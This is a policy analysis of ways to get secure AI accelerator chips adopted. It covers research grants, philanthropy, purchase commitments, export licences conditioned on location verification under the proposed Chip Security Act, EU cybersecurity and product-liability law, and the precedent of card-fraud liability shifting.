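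DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded CHERI's early development from 2010. In 2017 it announced SSITH, a programme that paid several teams to develop processors resistant to seven classes of hardware weakness that attackers exploit through software. DARPA then invited outsiders to attack the prototypes, an open test on a scale that few other secure-chip programmes have matched. In 2020 more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the prototypes and found ten vulnerabilities.

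Another DARPA programme, AISS, funded teams led by Synopsys and Northrop Grumman to automate adding security to chip designs. A designer would state how much area, power and speed to give up, and the tools would fit the protection within those limits. If this works, it lowers *F* for every later chip, including those from makers that never received a grant. But DARPA pays mainly for research, and even CHERI, one of its more successful investments, has taken more than fifteen years to approach commercial production.

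Far larger sums go to chip factories. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and a 25% tax credit for investment in plants, which Congress later raised to 35%. Companies that take the grants may not substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years, and they face limits on joint research with companies that the US government considers a threat. These conditions protect American supply and technology, but they do not require any chip to contain a root of trust or support attestation. Despite its name, the Secure Enclave programme, which awarded Intel up to $3 billion, pays for trusted domestic manufacturing of chips for the US government.

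The EU's Chips Act of 2023 comes slightly closer. It gives special status to plants that are the first of their kind in Europe. A plant can qualify because its process or products improve security, but it can also qualify through better computing power or energy use.

Factory subsidies go mostly to companies that manufacture chips, and a foundry cannot add a root of trust to a layout that Nvidia sends it. Subsidy conditions for foundries would do more good if they covered work the foundries control, such as protecting the masks and loading each chip's secret key.

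### Philanthropy for hardware-enabled mechanisms

A charity may have to pay for the first prototype of a feature that has no natural buyer. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, offered $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. It wanted designs usable within one to five years and preferred those that work on existing chips through new firmware or added parts. It also sought sealed enclosures, attempts to break existing and new protections, and founders for an organisation that would develop flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in two to three years.

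Longview's case for the spending depends on who might try to break the rules. Ordinary companies don't look for ways to break them, so Longview believes other methods can check these companies. A hostile state that doesn't mind being caught can probably defeat any mechanism. Between these are actors who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, and a mechanism can deter them by making it likely that an attempt would fail or be noticed. If few potential violators fall into this middle group, the mechanisms are worth much less.

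Ten million dollars can pay for building prototypes and for having people test their security by attacking them. That is a fifth of the $50 million development cost assumed for the illustrative accelerator feature, and it cannot get Nvidia to install the resulting technology. CNAS (2024) recommended that the US government fund this research directly and through partnerships with industry.

### Promising to buy

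In a purchase commitment, the buyer pays only if the product works. This approach has been tested with a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. Drug companies expected little profit from selling the vaccine in poor countries, and they feared that buyers would force the price down once the factories were built. To change this, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion under an arrangement that took effect in 2009.

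1. The donors bound themselves to pay for any vaccine that met a published specification. For example, it had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious infections in the target region.
2. Manufacturers developed vaccines and expanded their factories at their own risk.
3. The World Health Organization checked each vaccine's quality, and an independent committee decided whether it met the specification.
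4. A successful manufacturer agreed to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each.
5. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on early doses until the share ran out.

Each company's share of the money matched its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn an extra $225 million. The extra money covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses that each would supply over ten years. These early payments helped the companies recover the one-time cost, and the price cap kept later doses affordable.

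The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder found in a 2020 review of the scheme that coverage in the poor countries it served caught up with the global rate about five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is only one comparison, and the two vaccines differ in other ways. GSK's and Pfizer's products were also close to completion when the scheme began, so it tested whether a promise to buy expands production, not whether it can produce a technology that is still far from ready.

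Britain has since made an advance market commitment for AI chips. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* defines this as a binding promise to buy a product not yet on sale if it meets technical specifications agreed beforehand. The government raised its commitment from £100 million to £150 million. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai.

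The published aim is hardware that outperforms the best available now, and the announcements mention no security test. The British version also leaves little for latecomers, whereas the vaccine fund stayed open to any manufacturer that qualified, as the Serum Institute of India later did. An independent judge would be useful because a government fund has invested in both Fractile and OLIX.

### A specification for a secure accelerator

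A purchase commitment for secure accelerators would need requirements that a laboratory can test and a court can enforce. The table gives examples. The location figure comes from Longview, which considers an error of 100 to 500 kilometres precise enough for policy.

| Property | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 3% slower on named training and inference tasks | Software settings change the result |
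| Attestation | The signed report changes whenever testers alter the software of any component on a fixed list | New designs add components |
| Location | Correct to within 500 km, even when testers try to fake it | Needs trusted servers nearby |
| Tampering | Testers with a set budget and time cannot extract the keys, and an inspector can see that they tried | Better attackers may succeed later |

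The location requirement can be met from the speed of light alone only if a reply arrives within 3.3 milliseconds, which proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from a server. Longview suggests aiming for less than 5 milliseconds, which proves only that the chip is within 750 kilometres. The specification would also have to state any assumptions about network speeds.

Tamper resistance is harder to specify. Longview considers the current version of FIPS 140 a good starting point but expects that accelerators will need new research. Unlike the bacteria in a vaccine trial, an attacker can read the specification and prepare for what it omits. The buyer could reduce this risk by naming the kind of attacker the chips must resist, hiring the testers itself, and holding back part of the payment. On a $150 million commitment, for instance, it might keep $30 million until the chips had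 survived two years of open attack. A long delay would be hard on start-ups, which need the cash sooner.

Nvidia's B200 would not meet the 3% limit in training, because confidential computing reduces its speed by 10 to 13%. A buyer that wanted chips soon would have to accept a larger slowdown for training or limit the purchase commitment to inference.

### Subsidised pilots in public services

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes subsidising the first buyers of "governed" chips in poorer countries. These chips would attest to the rules they follow, and regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants development banks, technology cooperation agreements or special funds to help pay for the chips in health systems, farm advice services and education platforms. Smaller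 countries could pool their experts and equipment.

The subsidy would probably be well targeted, because a health service without accelerators is unlikely to have bought secure ones anyway. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions that offered GPUs. The pilots could also measure repair costs, false alarms and the work of running an attestation authority, none of which can be learned from a laboratory prototype.

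Hospitals would be a poor test of resistance to cheating, because they have little reason to break into their own chips and would rarely train a model large enough to trigger the logging rule Gomes proposes. Another proposed rule would restrict a chip that misses a scheduled check-in, so a failed internet connection could slow a clinic's diagnostic software. A pilot should therefore begin with confidential computing and attestation, which already exist and protect patients' records, and add restrictions only where an outage would do little harm.

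### Whether rich chip makers need the money

Nvidia made about $73 billion in profit in the year to January 2025, so it earns the example's $50 million development cost in roughly six hours. Critics of the vaccine commitment, including Médecins Sans Frontières, similarly objected to paying GSK and Pfizer, which were already profitable.

Rich companies will still leave out a feature that loses money, and rich buyers will still decline to pay $725 for a benefit of $500. But their wealth does weaken the case for a subsidy over a rule, because a rule can make the same companies bear the cost. With two million potential sales, the $300 subsidy would cost the government $345 million, and nearly half of that would go to customers who were already buying secure chips. When accelerators are scarce, Nvidia could also raise the price of the secure version and keep much of the subsidy.

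The objection is weaker against grants to small vendors, whose extra cost is mostly development, or to public services that could not otherwise buy secure chips. It is weakest against paying independent testers to attack the chips. Nvidia can afford to hire testers, but a government that relies on a location check or a sealed enclosure has good reason to choose and pay them itself.

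## Export permission in return for chip security

A government that licenses exports can offer chip makers access to foreign buyers instead of money. American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips in many countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences and can refuse them or attach conditions. It could require a security feature in every exported chip, or allow larger sales of chips that have the feature. In both cases the maker pays the feature's extra cost out of its foreign profits.

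Granting export permission in return for chip security suits location verification particularly well, because a licence condition costs taxpayers very little, whereas the government would have to keep paying a subsidy for every chip sold.

### What permission is worth to a chip maker

Suppose a chip maker earns $15,000 on each accelerator and needs export licences for 100,000 of them. The Commerce Department will grant the licences only if the chips can verify their location. This feature costs the maker $50 million to develop and $20 per chip to operate, or $52 million in total. The maker complies because the sales would earn it $1.5 billion.

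The chip maker might refuse if accelerators were scarce. If American customers would buy the same 100,000 chips at a profit of $14,500 each, losing the licences would cost the maker only $500 per chip, or $50 million, which is slightly less than the location checks would cost. Export permission is worth only the difference in profit between the foreign sale and the next best sale, so the government has the least bargaining power when demand is strongest.

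Customer distrust of a location check can cost a chip maker more than the check does. If a foreign buyer switches to another supplier because of the check, the maker loses $15,000 per chip, enough to operate the check on 750 chips.

If the government makes secure chips a condition of a maker's existing exports, a maker that refuses loses business it already has. If the government instead offers extra exports as a reward, the maker can decline and keep its current business, so the reward has to be worth more than the extra cost of security. However, a reward can make rivals compete to qualify, because if AMD's chips qualified first, AMD could sell in a market still closed to Nvidia.

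The government takes on risk when it grants export permission in return for chip security. If the security feature fails, chips will have gone to places where officials would otherwise have refused to allow them.

### Earlier bargains

The United States tried this kind of bargain with encryption in the 1990s, after the Clipper chip failed to attract private buyers. Companies could generally export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for an attacker to try every possible key. From January 1997, the government let a company export 56-bit products, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys, if the company promised to develop key recovery, a way for investigators to obtain the keys. Dozens of companies submitted plans, but few customers wanted key recovery, and foreign firms sold strong encryption without it. The government dropped the condition for 56-bit products in 1998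 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. It had granted export permission in return for plans that led to few lasting products, so a government offering a similar bargain for AI chips would do better to wait for working secure chips before it permits exports.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 offered data centre owners a similar exchange. Most countries would have faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced accelerators over several years, but a company that met strict security standards could have bought up to 320,000 over two years. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many would have accepted the exchange.

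Governments can also grant export permission in return for something other than security. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) cites this permission as an example of the administration loosening its restrictions. A chip maker that expects to get permission by paying or lobbying has less reason to invest in a security feature.

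### A "High Security" certification

One proposal would let a maker export additional chips if those chips earned a "High Security" certification. The certification would depend on the chip, whereas the diffusion rule was based mainly on who ran the data centre.

Officials would have to decide how many extra exports a certificate should allow. If they want to keep the number of smuggled chips from rising, exports can grow only by the same factor as the diversion rate falls. Suppose a country receives 10,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 10% of them, or 1,000. If smugglers divert only 2% of certified chips, the country could receive 50,000 without increasing the total smuggled. If the security feature reduces diversion only to 8%, the limit is 12,500.

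The maker's incentive also depends on how well the feature works. The extra 40,000 chips in the first case would earn the maker $600 million a year. The extra 2,500 in the second would earn $37.5 million, which would not cover the $50 million development cost in the first year. A weak feature therefore justifies only a small reward, which may not persuade anyone to develop it.

These rates are invented, and officials would struggle to measure the real ones because successful smugglers conceal their work. A chip's certificate also cannot show who rents the chip. For example, a Chinese company can remotely use an accelerator in an approved building in Malaysia.

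BIS addressed that problem with a separate rule. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

The same rule gives the government more to offer in return for chip security. A "High Security" certificate would be worth little for exports to countries where companies can already sell freely. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS added licence requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. It could now offer easier approval for chips with location verification going to those five countries. However, the exception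 covers some of the largest customers, who would gain nothing from the offer.

### What the Chip Security Act would accept

The Chip Security Act mainly sets a condition on exports, but it also makes some provision for rewards. The first version, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days. The later text gives Commerce more time and accepts other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association led to the longer deadlines.

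The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the version that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which it defines broadly.

| Accepted mechanism | How it works | Change to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone periodically visits the approved site and checks or counts the chips | None |
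| Company attestation | A trusted company periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips | None |
| Location verification | The chip answers a trusted server, and the time taken limits how far away it can be | Secure software or firmware |
| Other | Commerce decides that the method gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

A company attestation is a statement from a company, unlike remote attestation, where the statement comes from the chip. The company must be headquartered in the US, a subsidiary of a company that is, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

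Commerce could vary the requirement by region and by company. For instance, it might accept an attestation from a large American cloud operator in Japan but require location verification for a reseller's customers in Malaysia.

An exporter could therefore comply without selling a secure chip. This flexibility is sensible for a government that only wants to stop smuggling, because an audit may be cheaper than a new feature and would also work for chips designed years ago. But the Act could then reduce smuggling without doing much to spread secure chips. It is most likely to spread location checks in firmware, since audits are impractical for customers with a few chips each, and many of those customers will not qualify to make attestations.

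The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would cover accelerators designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors, network switches or gaming chips. A chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism unless someone transferred it. Commerce could still check its location and ownership, and keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

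### Deadlines and incentives

The table shows the timetable in the June draft, with dates for a law enacted on 31 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on exports |
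| 2 years | 31 December 2028 | Commerce reports on possible improvements, and again in each of the next three years |
| Up to 2 years after each assessment | End of 2030 for the first, if it finishes on the deadline | Commerce may require the improvements |

Commerce would have only 95 days between the deadlines for the proposed and final rules to hear from the public and make changes. This is short for the chip industry, especially for a rule that has to work in countries with their own laws on privacy and on where companies keep data. Rehman, however, complains that the deadlines are far too long given how soon AI could become much more powerful. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

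The first rule could rely only on techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the Act became law. Commerce would not have to wait for new chips, but it also could not use this rule to push makers towards better ones, which would have to wait for the later improvements.

The June draft's wording gives Commerce more discretion than the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June draft requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so if Commerce recommended modest measures, it would not have to require anything stronger.

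The draft also requires Commerce to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms, but does not specify them. Commerce's report to Congress must include any recommendations for letting exporters sell chips with the mechanisms to more countries. A "High Security" certificate could be part of such a recommendation. However, Commerce could recommend no such change, and a chip maker cannot base an investment on a reward that officials may never offer.

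### What the draft does not direct

Under several clauses that respond to chip makers' fears, the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to impose requirements on chips in the United States.

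These clauses mean that nobody can cite the Act as an instruction to Commerce to do such things, but they do not forbid Commerce from doing them. Since Commerce *may* require improved mechanisms later, it could argue that the Act lets it require new hardware then. A chip maker would therefore have good reason to want a firmer promise.

The draft similarly does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to foundries that only manufacture chips, so the burden would fall on Nvidia and AMD, not TSMC. This makes sense for firmware, which the designer controls, but is less helpful for protecting the secret key that each chip receives during manufacturing or testing. Commerce could still ask foundries for information to keep its register up to date.

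Chips sold in the United States are exempt, so if location verification is only firmware, a maker can leave it off those chips at almost no cost, and American buyers will not get it. If Commerce later required a hardened module in the silicon, the maker would probably include it in every chip to avoid making a second version.

### The December defence bill

As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), and on 8 December negotiators from both chambers released a combined text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would then need Senate approval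 and the president's signature. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the chip measures are much more likely to become law as part of this bill than on their own.

The main requirement remains. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that exported data-centre AI chips would have to carry a security mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted, and that the rule could cover the Nvidia chips that South Korean companies buy. The deadlines and exceptions described above come from the June draft, and negotiators were free to change them.

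Other parts of the bill limit how far export permission could reward chip makers for security. Commerce would have to refuse licences to export chips above a certain performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. It could not change that level for 18 months, which would block Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least that long. For less powerful controlled chips, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number supplied to American customers. Commerce would also have to send each application and draft licence for these chips to Congress at least 15 days before approving it. By this account, even a perfectly secure Blackwell chip could not go to China, so the reward for security would have to be easier access to other countries, such as the five covered by the November rule.

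The measures gained support for reasons unrelated to the technology. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes their progress to criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The measures may still be good policy, but their progress is not evidence that location checks have improved.

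### What compliance would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) is the main official cost estimate and covers the version of the bill that the House committee approved in March. The office expects BIS to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The new employees would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports. Their listed tasks do not include visiting data centres, so BIS would probably need more people if it wanted to check many chips itself.

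The estimate does not include the extra cost per chip. The office measures costs to companies only when they come from a "mandate", and it does not count the conditions of an export licence as one, because exporters already need a licence and have no right to expect approval. The only mandate it found requires companies without licences to provide information on request. It expects this to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold for counting a private mandate as large.

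The actual premium would depend on the mechanism. Suppose an auditor charges $20,000 per visit and goes twice a year for five years, or $200,000 in total. The audits would cost $100 per chip at a site with 2,000 accelerators, but $4,000 per chip at a site with 50, which is 13% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Verifying location through firmware costs about the same per chip at both sites, so even an exporter that dislikes location verification may choose it for small customers.

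A full comparison would also include delays. If a licence arrives three months late, the buyer loses three months' use of the chips, which could easily be worth more than the mechanism costs. Faster approval for chips with location verification might therefore be a valuable reward, and the government could offer it without allowing more chips to be exported.

### Whether location checks are feasible and safe

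Nvidia had said it could not track its chips after selling them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who supported the Act, disagreed. He told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Two people with direct knowledge also told Reuters that Google was already tracking AI chips in its own data centres.

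Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software then weakened the feasibility objection by showing that a rough location check can run on existing hardware. Nvidia says the software can report on a chip but cannot control it. However, customers install it voluntarily, and a smuggler would leave it out. To enforce a rule, a regulator would have to treat a chip's failure to report as a reason to investigate. The June draft would let Commerce require companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm after a reasonable time for repairs.

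The security objection is stronger. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that back doors and kill switches would give hackers a way into critical systems, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. A secret back door or a kill switch would be a serious danger, since anyone who stole the controlling key might shut down hospitals or banks.

A location check needs much less control over the chip, since it does not have to read the customer's data or be able to stop the chip. The June draft also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and it tells Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers improvements. Supporters have the stronger argument on this point, provided the mechanism stays as simple as they describe.

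Some risk would remain even then. Extra firmware may contain bugs, so the draft would require Commerce to study whether improved mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. Spies may also target the register of exported chips. Without hacking any chips, a spy who copied it would learn where America's allies keep their largest AI clusters and who uses them.

### China's suspicions

Chinese officials treated location tracking as a threat before any law required it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

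The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In October, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95% to zero.

Most of that fall had causes other than the proposed location checks. American export controls had already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing wanted its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The accusation about back doors may have been sincere or a pretext for favouring those suppliers. Either way, the Act's promise of simple location checks would be unlikely to win back a government that was suspicious of Nvidia's chips even without such checks.

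China's public response to the three chip measures in July 2026 was broader. Chow reports that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned arbitrary damage to global supply chains and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling" Chinese companies. He objected to losing access to technology, and redesigning a location check would not resolve that objection.

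### Losing buyers to foreign rivals

The sales at risk are mostly in countries that can still buy American accelerators. A data-centre company in the Gulf or South-East Asia might worry that a location check would reveal its business to the American government, or that a later administration would add a kill switch. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would not avoid the rule, because both would have to comply, so the company would have to buy from a foreign supplier, most likely Chinese, or go without.

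For now, such a buyer has few good alternatives. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Output has probably grown since then, but a foreign customer must also consider how fast the chips are and whether they will run its software. Most buyers would probably tolerate a cheap location check as long as American chips remained much better. They would be less tolerant if the gap closed or if the check regularly interrupted their work.

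The June draft includes a waiver for this situation. Each year Commerce would assess how foreign chips compare with American ones. It could waive the Act's requirements after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but only if it found that

- the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness,
- imposing them was inconsistent with national security, and
- its other export-control powers had not dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules.

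Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These tests should prevent a chip maker from escaping the rule merely by predicting lost sales. But by the time foreign chips are on sale in sufficient volume to meet the tests, some customers will have rewritten their software for those chips and may not come back when Commerce lifts the requirement.

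Commerce could reduce the risk earlier by quickly approving exports of chips that have a location check. A company in Singapore that now has to wait for a licence might prefer such a chip to an unmonitored one that could take months to arrive. Chip makers would also have a reason to improve the check, because each improvement could open more markets. This would work only if Commerce kept refusing or delaying licences for chips without the feature, even under pressure from the companies that sell them.

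## Product law, liability and insurance

Export conditions affect only the chips that a company sells abroad. In its own market, a government can ban the sale of chips that fall below a minimum security standard, or make someone pay for the harm an insecure chip causes. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging more to customers with poor security.

### What the EU requires of chip makers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets minimum security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A component sold separately counts as a product, so the Act applies to both the microcontroller that a chip maker sells to a toy company and the finished toy. It exempts most medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, and products made only for defence.

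Before selling a chip, the maker has to assess the risks of its expected use, design the chip to deal with them and document the result. The chip must reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The maker must then deal with new vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the chip's expected life if that is shorter. If the maker finds a flaw in somebody else's component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. This could help maintain open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

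The Act does not name technologies, so a maker can comply without CHERI, confidential computing or a sealed enclosure if its risk assessment shows that simpler measures are enough. The Act will therefore probably do more to spread signed firmware and regular updates than to spread expensive features. It also gives makers no reason to add location verification.

Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the European authorities within 24 hours. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that this duty covers products sold before the Act took full effect, even those the maker no longer supports.

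Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, so its maximum fine would have been about $3.3 billion. If a required feature cost $50 million to develop, as in the earlier example, a 1.5% chance of that fine would justify the expense. If the feature cost $725 on each of two million chips, or $1.45 billion, the chance would have to be at least 44%. Fines alone are therefore better at getting makers to adopt cheap features than expensive ones. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which could cost the maker far more.

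### Important and critical chips

The Act divides products into classes by how much harm a failure could do, and the class determines who checks them. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Class I includes processors, microcontrollers, application-specific chips (ASICs) and reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), if they have security functions.

| Class | Chips | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chips whose main function is not on either list | The maker |
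| Important, Class I | Processors, microcontrollers, ASICs and FPGAs with security functions | The maker, if it follows an officially recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an independent body |
| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers | An independent body |
| Critical | Smart cards and secure elements | An independent body, unless the European Commission decides to require an EU security certificate |

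The European Commission (2025) describes a secure element as a microcontroller or processor whose security functions include tamper evidence. The chip on a bank card is an example.

The law firm HSF Kramer explains that a product's class depends on its main purpose, not on every part inside it. A laptop does not become a critical product because it contains a secure element. This keeps the burden manageable, but an independent assessor might never examine how the laptop maker connected the secure element to the rest of the laptop.

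The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a data-centre AI accelerator sold in the EU, since it is hardware that connects to other devices. The accelerator probably belongs in the ordinary class because its main purpose is computation, even though it contains a root of trust. However, the draft standard for Class I processors, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026), covers those meant to help secure wider products, networks and services. A regulator could therefore argue that an accelerator sold for confidential computing belongs in Class I. Nvidia would then need to follow a recognised standard or scheme, or hire an independent assessor.

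The Act applies only to products that a company supplies to others. When Google rents out computing time on accelerators it designed, it sells a service, and a separate EU directive covers cloud security. Different rules could therefore apply to the same chip depending on whether a customer buys or rents it.

### Late standards

The Act's requirements are general, so chip makers need detailed standards that explain how to comply. According to *Where the CRA stands today* (2026), from the independent tracker cyberresilienceact.eu, the European standards bodies accepted a request for about 41 standards. By November 2026 they had approved the first two, on vocabulary and general principles. Following a standard counts as evidence of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission had not yet cited any.

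Until that happens, makers of Class I chips cannot rely on these standards to assess themselves. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) warns that many may have to use independent assessors instead, and that citation has historically taken months. In July, the Commission proposed delaying the standards by two months. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that on 10 November the Commission extended some general deadlines and all product-specific ones by three months. The Act's own dates did not change.

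| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on appointing independent assessors took effect |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers had to start reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Countries should have appointed enough assessors |
| End of January 2027 | Product-specific standards due, after the extension |
| 30 October 2027 | Standards for general technical measures due |
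| 11 December 2027 | All the other requirements take effect |

The last of these standards is due six weeks before makers have to comply. That is too late to change a chip's silicon, so designers have to work from drafts. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline also includes its first guidance, published in July. It is more than 80 pages long and non-binding, but Jones Day expects regulators and assessors to use it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

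The drafts also show which attackers the EU has in mind. Class I chips have to resist software and network attacks, but their makers do not claim physical tamper resistance, according to BSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities*. Even the draft for Class II, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), is for places where attackers have fairly limited abilities. The draft for smart cards and secure elements covers advanced physical attacks. An accelerator that met only the first two standards could still be easy for a smuggler with a well-equipped laboratory to attack.

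### Who pays for card fraud

Liability can get secure chips adopted without a law requiring them. The best example is the American switch to chip cards. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip uses a secret key to produce a different code for each payment.

Chip cards protected shoppers only in shops that could read them, and banks and shops each waited for the other to adopt the chip. Banks generally bore the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. In October 2015 the main card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, changed their rules so that the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip.

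| Genuine card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for a counterfeit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Bank |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Shop |
| Chip | Reads chips | Bank |

Suppose counterfeiting costs a bank $1 per card each year and a chip adds 50 cents a year to the cost of a card. If only 10% of shops can read chips, chip cards save the bank about 10 cents per card under the old rules, which is less than the chip costs, so the bank waits. Under the new rules they save it the whole dollar, because the 90% of shops that can't read chips have to cover their own counterfeiting losses. The bank then gains from switching even if no other company does.

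Under the new rules, a shop that keeps its old terminal loses more as more banks switch to chip cards. Suppose a shop takes $300 a year in counterfeit payments and a chip reader costs $100 a year. Under the old rules, the shop lost nothing by keeping its old terminal. Under the new ones, it would lose $60 a year if 20% of the copied cards had chips, and $240 if 80% did, so it buys a reader once enough banks have switched. A small shop with $50 of fraud a year never has a reason to buy one, and society may not gain if it does.

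According to Visa, the number of American shops that accepted chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than three million by the end of 2018. Visa also reported that losses from counterfeit cards fell by 76% over that period at shops that had upgraded. The networks gave petrol stations until 2021 to upgrade, because replacing the readers in fuel pumps cost much more.

Total card fraud rose at first. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote payments, such as those made online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. The chip does not protect a payment when the customer types a card number into a website. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of the increase in remote fraud came from criminals changing their methods.

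Card networks had advantages that a regulator of AI chips would lack. They had agreements covering both banks and shops, each fraudulent payment had an exact value, and the payment record showed whether the terminal had read the chip. A cloud contract could copy part of this by making the operator pay for data stolen from a machine if it had not provided the confidential computing it promised. The attestation record would help settle who was at fault. However, a stolen AI model would be harder to value than a fraudulent payment, and the contract would not compensate outsiders whom the thief later harmed.

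### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. As under the old directive, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The new version makes several changes that matter for chips:

- Software, including firmware, counts as a product.
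- Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective.
- A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update while the product is under its control.
- A hacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product also caused the harm.
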